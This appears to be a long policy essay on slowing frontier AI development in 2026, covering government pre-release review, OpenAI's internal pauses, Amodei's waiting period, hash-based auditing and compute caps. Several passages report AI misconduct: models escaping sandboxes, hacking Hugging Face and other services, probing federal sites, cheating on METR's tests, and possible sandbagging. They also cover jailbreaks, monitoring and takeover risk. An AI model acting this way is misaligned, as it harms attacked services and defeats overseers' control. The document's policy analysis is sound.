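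Smaller AI companies have a particular grievance because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of their largest competitors, commented on the draft. A company that officials did not brief has to decide whether to opt in without knowing what it would be agreeing to. Nolan (2026) summarises the critics' fear as Washington "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". The White House says it is talking to "many more" companies than those three. Starting with them was sensible because they were among the most likely to build a covered model, but that does not justify withholding the finished rules from everyone else.

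The administration treated the leading companies differently in June. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers and had a full release within two weeks, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on the day GPT-5.6's preview began, the government let Anthropic offer its restricted model, Mythos 5, to roughly 100 companies and agencies. Officials had a reason to be stricter with Anthropic, because researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They may also have been motivated by a quarrel with the company. Published criteria would let outsiders judge which explanation was right.

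### What 30 days can reveal

If the British institute could find universal jailbreaks within hours, a month is long enough to discover serious weaknesses. It is much less likely to be enough to repair them all and test the repairs, let alone show that no others exist. The order does not say what happens if the government finds a problem on the thirtieth day. A fixed limit may also push reviewers to hurry at the end, as with the FDA's deadlines.

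How much a review finds depends on its equipment and staff as well as its length. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. To do as much in 30 days, a government laboratory would need to run about 970 of those chips continuously.

More time would not solve every problem either. When METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the model cheated so often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test, that METR did not consider the result reliable. Another month with the same tests would probably have produced more cheating. Evaluators need tests that are harder to cheat on, which they can build before a review starts.

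Thirty days is too short for defenders to fix the flaws a new model can find. Even the quickest projects in Anthropic's programme needed about three months to find a flaw, patch it and get the patch installed. If the review is meant to protect defenders, most of those three months must come from the partner stage, and the order sets no minimum or maximum length for that stage.

### Rivals abroad

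A Chinese developer has little reason to submit a model to the NSA, so the delay mainly affects American companies. If foreign rivals are three months behind, a 13-day preview uses up about a seventh of the lead in release dates, and a 57-day wait nearly two thirds.

The loss from delaying a release is mostly commercial. The developer can keep using the model internally and training the next one during the delay, so the American lead in capability need not shrink. Customers lose more because they have to use an older model or buy from someone else. A short delay seems acceptable if it lets the developer fix known jailbreaks, but holding back an American model protects very little once a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally capable one.

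Secrecy may also make it harder to work with allies. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American companies could no longer have their models tested before release by the British institute, whose jailbreaks led to some of the few documented repairs to GPT-5.6.

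## Pauses and waiting periods inside AI companies

The 30-day American review ends when a developer first releases a model to outside partners, but the developer can use the model internally long before that. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The first partners got it 42 days later. The public waited 105 days for Fable 5, which is about the current doubling time of the best models' time horizon.

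Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, including for research, whether or not anyone outside can use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that tests just before release come too late for some risks. Before release, employees can misuse a model, thieves can steal it, and it can act against its developer's wishes. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier and forecast them before training starts.

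A rule that delays only the release can widen the gap between the models a company has and the models the public knows about. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they deploy a frontier model publicly. If such a rule holds up the release but not the research, officials and voters judge AI by models the company has already surpassed. For this reason, *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends delaying release only if development and internal use slow down too. But release also gives the model to criminals and rival laboratories, so holding back a model like Mythos Preview still looks wise in the short run.

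The internal use that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, which in turn build better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats this as a range of activities. He notes that AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor without any human taking part or understanding how it did so. He calls this "full RSI", thinks it may be possible soon and believes no company should do it. Companies are already some way along this range, so a law against recursive self-improvement would have to specify how far they may go.

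### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted work on its unreleased models at least three times in 2026. The first time, a model built for long tasks got out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI cut off its staff's access to the model, then restored limited access some weeks later with new monitoring. To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor.

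OpenAI described all this on 20 July. A day later, it disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had switched off the new safeguards because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack.

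After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is trained towards behaviour that earns a reward, so it often needs tools and something to use them on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives a second reason for the halt: early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

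By the time OpenAI announced this partial pause, smaller training runs and tests had resumed, but the largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. OpenAI had meanwhile isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the job. The monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored, and OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays".

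These measures did not prevent the next breach. On 20 September a model was training on a search task with an offline copy of the web when it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the domain-name filter. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The company admitted that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet.

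OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the breach, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider halt was probably shorter than 11 days, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to just after 25 September, when the company disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer.

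Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and release, and the company reviews a model before it moves to the next stage. Software stops a training job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. This circuit breaker is much faster than August's two half-hours, but the 35 seconds start with the order, so the full response lag also includes the time it takes somebody to notice the problem.

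OpenAI fixed specific faults during each pause, but only after a model had found them. Its condition for ending a pause also became much easier to check. In August, the company wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend, before starting its largest run. In September, it promised to confirm that the gap was closed and have testers attack the system again.

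OpenAI still decides for itself when it has done enough to end a pause. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, written after the July incidents, criticizes the company for lifting its pauses by a standard it has never published. OpenAI's rules for a model at the Critical level require a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", which is circular unless somebody defines the standard. Other AI companies have much the same problem. Their safety policies describe in some detail the capabilities that trigger action, but rarely the conditions for resuming.

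During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation, as a goal. Outsiders could use such documents to judge a decision to restart, if they were allowed to read them. OpenAI will probably need these documents because it expects to "hit pause" again.

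### Amodei's waiting period

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, a waiting period applies to every sufficiently strong new model, even if nothing has gone wrong. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed requiring one by law. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use it to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

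The wait blocks only one use of the model. The company can still test the model, study its safety and sell it to customers, so it loses much less income than it would from a delayed release. The public could be using a model before the company's own AI researchers are.

Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying a pretraining run by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data.

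Amodei does not want a complete halt. He thinks one is infeasible, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead, and undesirable because AI could advance medicine and science.

### A fingerprint and a clock

Amodei's proposal doesn't specify when the wait starts or how anyone would know that a company had observed it. A few weeks earlier, Anna Wang (2026) had worked out a more detailed scheme in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Her scheme is stricter than Amodei's because staff may use the new model only for safety testing until the wait ends.

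During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Under Wang's scheme, the developer computes a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use and sends the hash to an auditor. The hash is a fingerprint of the model's weights, so the auditor can confirm which model the developer filed without receiving a copy that could be stolen. Anthropic uses hashes in a similar way for software flaws it has yet to publish.

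Filing the hash starts the waiting period. The legislature would initially set it at 10 days and might raise it in steps to 90. Wang expects longer waits to become necessary because some faults of stronger models take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks.

The developer may continue training the checkpoint in the meantime. Wang considered forbidding this but decided against it, because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped the training, and because stopping would build up an overhang of untried methods.

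The scheme covers a family of models once any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Models below a minimum level of ability are exempt. A developer that wrongly claims its model is not covered faces a penalty, but Wang leaves undecided what that penalty would be.

There is an exception for emergencies. If, for example, a harmful model is already doing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor can release that checkpoint early, for that incident only. A public body must then confirm or revoke the permission.

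Suppose a developer files a checkpoint every week and the wait is 10 days. After the first 10 days, a checkpoint clears every week, so the newest model available to staff is between 10 and 17 days old. Researchers always have a model to work with, though it is slightly out of date, and this greatly affects how much time the wait can gain.

### Research with nine-month-old models

In August 2026 *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a much longer lag, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. It came from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*. At the current doubling time, the best model's time horizon would be 5.7 times as long as that of the newest model allowed to do research, compared with about 1.8 times under Amodei's 90 days and 1.09 times under Anthropic's 14 days.

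The nine-month rule would delay the point at which a model doing the research is capable of sabotaging it or of secretly shaping its successor to share its aims. Companies would also have more reason to release new models promptly, since they could not use them for research anyway. The rule would slow progress most if AI is speeding up research dramatically, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect only a small slowdown.

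*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) describes a related proposal, a "freeze", which restricts models by capability instead of age. Companies could not use any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research. A freeze does not loosen on a set date, so someone would have to decide when to raise the level.

### How much time a wait buys

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström estimates how much delay the waits would add. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days add 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

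Progress would not stop, since researchers would continue with the previous model. Suppose that AI does all the research and that a quantity x measures both how capable the best model is and how fast it can do research. With a wait of w, the model doing the research is always w out of date:

x′(t) = r·x(t − w)

Without a wait, x grows at rate r. With one, it still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate λ. Putting x = e^(λt) into the equation gives

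λ = r·e^(−λw)

The table solves this for a doubling time that would be 3.6 months without a wait.

| Waiting period | Doubling time if AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months |
| 14 days | 3.9 months |
| 60 days | 4.8 months |
| 90 days | 5.3 months |
| 9 months | 7.9 months |

Overseers correcting a growing problem can tolerate a delay of at most 5.2 months. The 14-day wait would raise that limit to 5.6 months, and the nine-month rule would raise it to 11.4, still well short of an 18-month response lag.

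The equation also shows when multiplying gives the right answer. A short wait adds about one waiting period to the time each 2.7-fold increase in x takes, however many models the company trains along the way. Häggström's 84 days would therefore be roughly right if each generation were 2.7 times as capable as the last and people contributed nothing to the research. The wait causes less delay while people still do much of the research, because their work does not depend on which model is available.

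In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's far more detailed model to estimate the delays. The model's first milestone is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
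|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In these results, a wait delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by nearly twice that. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the same model to a later milestone, AI far more capable than any human. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposal would fall well short of the extra year or two he had hoped for in his first essay on pacing.

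Delaying the pretraining run gains even less time. Lifland calculates that a six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the run with better methods.

These figures are very uncertain. Each is the middle of a wide range of simulated futures, in a model that predicts AI will take over AI research within a few years. Lifland also assumes, generously by his own account, that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to major new models, smaller improvements would reach researchers at once and the delay would shrink. The estimate for 14 days likewise depends on the policy staying in force throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI research speeds itself up. A wait that only Anthropic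 observed would not slow its competitors.

The AI Futures Project wants a much slower pace than Amodei does, so a low estimate of the delay helps its case for stronger measures. But the simple equation, which doesn't depend on the group's forecasts, also gives small delays for small waits, so the finding that a 14-day wait causes a delay of weeks rather than months is probably sound.

### Is a fortnight worth having?

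Häggström says that the inadequacy of Anthropic's offer nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. (By the equation above, a 14-day wait reduces the speed from 90 to about 83.)

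Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do, but Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to do the same. His argument is hard to resist if one accepts his estimate of the danger. Amodei does not accept it. He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

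Lifland, who also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, is less critical of the 14 days. He calls the delay "non-negligible" and sees the experiment as useful practice. Anthropic can find out whether it is able to keep a new model out of capabilities research while the rest of the company uses it, and which tasks are hard to classify. Legislators will need to know this before they write a 60-day rule, but they will learn it only if Anthropic publishes the results, including any exceptions it made.

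Two weeks is also rather short for testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025. Fourteen days contain only ten business days, and the 10-day wait Wang would start with contains six to eight. Evaluators can find gross faults in that time, but they can finish the remaining tests only if they start before training ends. A wait of 60 to 90 days leaves enough time for the tests and some repairs.

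The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that companies should not be allowed to use a model to help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, had suggested a similar rule without the 90-day minimum. Millions of users would find faults that a company's testers had missed, and everyone could see how fast AI was improving.

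Otherwise, Patel expects companies to keep their best models to themselves. A release takes a lot of work on safeguards, legal questions and features that AI researchers don't need, which slows down the next model. He also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to use for building its successor.

That last argument is right about some dangers but not all. Anonymous customers might use a model's hacking skills for crime, whereas Anthropic knows who its employees are and can watch what they do, so a model may be safe for them to use but not for the public. If the model itself might deceive people or sabotage their work, the risk is at least as serious inside the company, where it could corrupt the next model's training. Patel would let companies release a version with safeguards, such as Fable, while researchers use the unrestricted one, which would solve most of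 the problem.

### What counts as a new model, and who checks

Every version of the waiting period depends on deciding what counts as a new model. Amodei's applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's to those that advance the frontier, but companies improve their models continuously. If each version were compared only with the one before it, a company could make ten improvements of 5 per cent, end up with a model 63 per cent better and never have to wait. Wang's scheme prevents this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait. If "substantially" meant 20 per cent, the fourth of these improvements would trigger a wait.

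Measuring capability is still a problem. A company could train a model to do badly on the official tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model briefly on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jump. Improvements outside the model are harder to deal with. Better tools, or a better way of dividing work among many copies, can make an old model much more useful for research without changing its weights or hash.

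Auditors also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Teaching a model to report its own mistakes is safety research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety work, testing and monitoring, and would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Dropping them would be a loss, because safety researchers would then have to study the newest model without its help.

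Finally, someone has to check that the company is complying. A hash proves that a model is the one on file, but it cannot show whether staff used the model before filing it or used another model they never filed. To detect that, auditors need records of the work itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, recording the person responsible, the time, the chips used and any model involved, and that an outside auditor verify the logs. The system is designed to enforce limits on computing power, but the same logs could show whether a model was used for research during its waiting period.

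Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, who could look for violations of the 14-day promise. At present, they could only report any they found. Wang's penalty and Amodei's longer wait would both require a law.

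## Proposals to limit the speed of AI research across companies and countries

A law on waiting periods would bind companies in only one country. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for tools that could slow AI research in several countries at once.

### The July letter

Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. The signatories thought their companies might be close to automating AI research, and saw a real risk that progress would then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development if that became necessary.

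The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) overlooked this and described the request as a call for a slowdown until people can be sure of controlling the models. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be needed. He thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

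The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count later reached 1,376, and at least a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, according to Deseret News. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports an early tally by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

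Critics suspected the signatories of advertising their products' power or of wanting rules that would shut out smaller competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that every signatory he knew was sincere. The letter is good evidence that many people who build these models are worried, but weaker evidence that their companies would accept a real slowdown, because a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing research into future tools.

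### Why companies hesitate to slow down alone

The signatories said they asked the government mainly because of competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company or country was willing to stop alone. His colleague Jason Wolfe added that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk.

A game with two companies, A and B, illustrates the problem. Each can slow down or race. If they make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. If there is a catastrophe, both earn nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both slow down, 30 per cent if only one races and 40 per cent if both race. The table gives the average earnings these invented numbers imply, with A's first.

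| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| A races | 56, 14 | 30, 30 |

A earns more by racing whatever B does. It earns 56 instead of 45 if B slows down, and 30 instead of 14 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 30 each, although each would earn 45 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if the companies' leaders count the catastrophe itself as a loss, C, in addition to the lost income. If C is below 55, each company still races whatever the other does. If C is between 55 and 160, each prefers to do whatever the other does. When C is 100, for example, A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B will too. If C is above 160, A should slow down even if B races.

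A company in the lowest range will slow down only if a law or some other penalty forces it to. One in the middle range may need only good evidence about its rivals, which is why so many of the proposals concern inspection. Häggström, who wants companies to delay whatever others do, in effect puts C very high.

AI companies could agree to slow down together, but competitors who jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that American antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. A slowdown required by the government would largely avoid this problem.

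josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, takes the common view that a unilateral slowdown does not work. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks people who hold this view have considered only the worst version. In his version, one leading company stops its capabilities research on its own terms and moves the staff to safety work and products. If nobody follows, it starts again. The company then risks a few months of its lead instead of the whole market. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that others pause, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

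### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, six weeks after signing the letter, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, in which many agents worked together and some sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

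His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

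Amodei thinks the pause some campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

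According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Karpf agreed that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The plan partly meets this objection, because Amodei wants governments to require every company to take the first step. Still, a company that is ahead has an obvious interest in rules that keep every company in its current position.

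In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei was trying to slow China down while admitting he would eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In Britain, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) complained instead that the plan would help China.

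Xiang identified a conflict between the second and third steps. A larger American lead lets American companies slow down for longer without losing it, but the measures that enlarge the lead also give China less reason to trust an agreement.

### Counting and capping computing power

Neither the letter nor the essay specified how to slow research. The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, whose members want to limit the computing power that companies devote to research. Computing power is convenient to regulate because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough to build frontier models, as the United Nations (2025) explained in a brief on verification.

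Dean and Larsen's first step is to account for how each company uses its chips. The account would draw on the company's audited job logs and convert time on different kinds of chip into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs. Any job that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. That includes training, experiments on new methods, generating training data and running the company's own AI agents for any of these purposes. The company would add an estimate for idle chips and publish the totals.

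In August the AI Futures Project suggested reserving at least 70 per cent of a company's computing power for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities research. The November proposal by Dean and Larsen is looser. The table compares the August minimums with their illustrative, rounded figures for a company before and after it shifts resources.

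| Use of computing power | Example before | Example after | August proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | At least 70% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% | No set share |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | The remaining 5% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% | At least 25%, published |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | No set share |

The customer minimum lets a company keep earning money from its chips while it does less research with them. But a company could disguise research as customer service by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

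The safety minimum requires telling safety research from capabilities research, which is difficult. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of all work done with that 25 per cent. A company that used it for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Full publication could also make the safety work less useful, since companies would keep their best methods out of any experiment they had to publish. The group would start the minimum at about 5 per cent, let companies keep some secrets with auditors' approval, and raise the minimum once the rules were producing real safety research.

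The simplest limit would require AI companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would amount to a pause in research. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this with almost no preparation, but sees it as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and people could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

### How much time a cap buys

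Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate assumes a very early start, and it holds only if all the leading companies obey the cap and none does research on chips left out of its accounts.

A year is at least plausible. Cutting research from 64 to 15 per cent of a company's computing power reduces it by a factor of about 4.3, or 2.1 doublings. If the company's total computing power doubled every six months, the capped research would return to its original size in about 13 months, and if the total doubled once a year, in 25 months. This simple calculation ignores the discoveries the company would have made in the meantime and used to speed up later research.

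A cap set as a percentage of a company's computing grows looser as the company buys more chips. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed cap instead, which would limit each company's computing for AI research to either zero or 10 per cent of its total computing at the end of 2026.

Even Dean and Larsen expect one year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to negotiate a more durable agreement.

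An economic model casts some doubt on whether the delay itself is what reduces the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. In both cases, the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

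These results depend on how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan's regulator also isn't allowed to delay any capability beyond a deadline, so we can learn little from the model about a slowdown lasting many years. But the model is a good reason for a slowdown plan to specify what companies must do with the chips they take away from capabilities research.

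### Letting work continue if it is safe

A cap applies equally to careful and careless work. An alternative is to let a company continue if it can show that the risk is low enough, for instance with a safety case that outside auditors accept. Lifland reports that Amodei prefers this approach. In his second essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

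The AI Futures Project described a version with a numerical risk limit in August. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and stop the company from exceeding a limit, such as 1 per cent a month.

The group chose a monthly limit of 1 per cent by assuming that a full-speed transition from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. It thought regulation might reduce this risk to about 40 per cent without letting China get ahead. If three companies each run a risk of 1 per cent a month, the combined risk reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months. If the slower transition took 30 months, the combined risk would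 be 60 per cent. The monthly limit therefore has to be lower for a longer transition, or much of the benefit of slowing down is lost.

The group admits that 40 per cent is a very high risk to permit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk limit is attractive because it rewards a company for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. A company could move faster if it chose a design whose reasoning people can read, or monitored its models more closely. If the company caught a model trying to pass its aims on to its successor, it would have to withdraw that model, whereas a cap would let the work continue at 15 per cent. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant cap gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can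 do more of the safety research.

By late November the group was publishing arguments against relying on this method for now. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company may also fail to protect a dangerous discovery from theft, which a safety case about releasing a model would not cover.

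His stronger objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies with billions of dollars at stake pressed them to approve models. Westover expects that the companies would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others, or delay a safe model for too long.

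OpenAI's September breach supports him, because the company's safety case had assumed that such a breach could not happen. The FDA can rely on judgement partly because drug trials directly measure the benefits and many of the harms, and Waymo's safety case draws on millions of miles of driving. An AI company has no comparable record for a kind of model that does not exist yet, and it cannot safely collect one by letting catastrophes happen.

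For the next year or two, a cap seems the more dependable way to gain time, because auditors can count chips much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a takeover. Risk assessments are still useful for deciding how tight the cap should be, and could replace it if the science improves.

### When to start

The Institute for Progress is not convinced that anyone needs to slow down yet. It sees good evidence that AI companies are automating their research, but much less evidence about how much this speeds up progress or how dangerous it would be. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The economics blog Noahpinion makes a similar argument and adds that a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns to research could hold progress back.

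The evidence of faster progress has become stronger since IFP used a doubling time of about seven months for the time horizon. METR's November figure was 3.6 months. However, a trend measured mostly on software tasks does not show how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing the research.

IFP proposes an "if-then" plan in which officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, officials would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that work to serving customers, developing new applications or improving safety. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. People who disagree about whether automated research will take off could accept the same threshold, because skeptics would not expect any company to reach it.

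There may be little time between reaching a threshold and passing far beyond it, so the plan works only if officials have set up the measurements and the response beforehand. Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are about this preparation. For example, it wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should start by the time companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive limits would be good today, but they all want companies to start practising with moderate ones.

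In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects politicians to act even if experts haven't agreed on a method. He thinks that after enough incidents they will look for a clever way to slow AI, and that if nobody offers one, they will shut down a company or two. He recommends preparing three tools and using them in sequence: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time.

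Leicht also argues that if AI advances slowly enough for hospitals, banks and legislators to adapt, governments have less reason to take control of the industry. This argument might appeal to people who dislike regulation. But he is wary of input limits because companies could game them fairly easily.

### Those who want a halt

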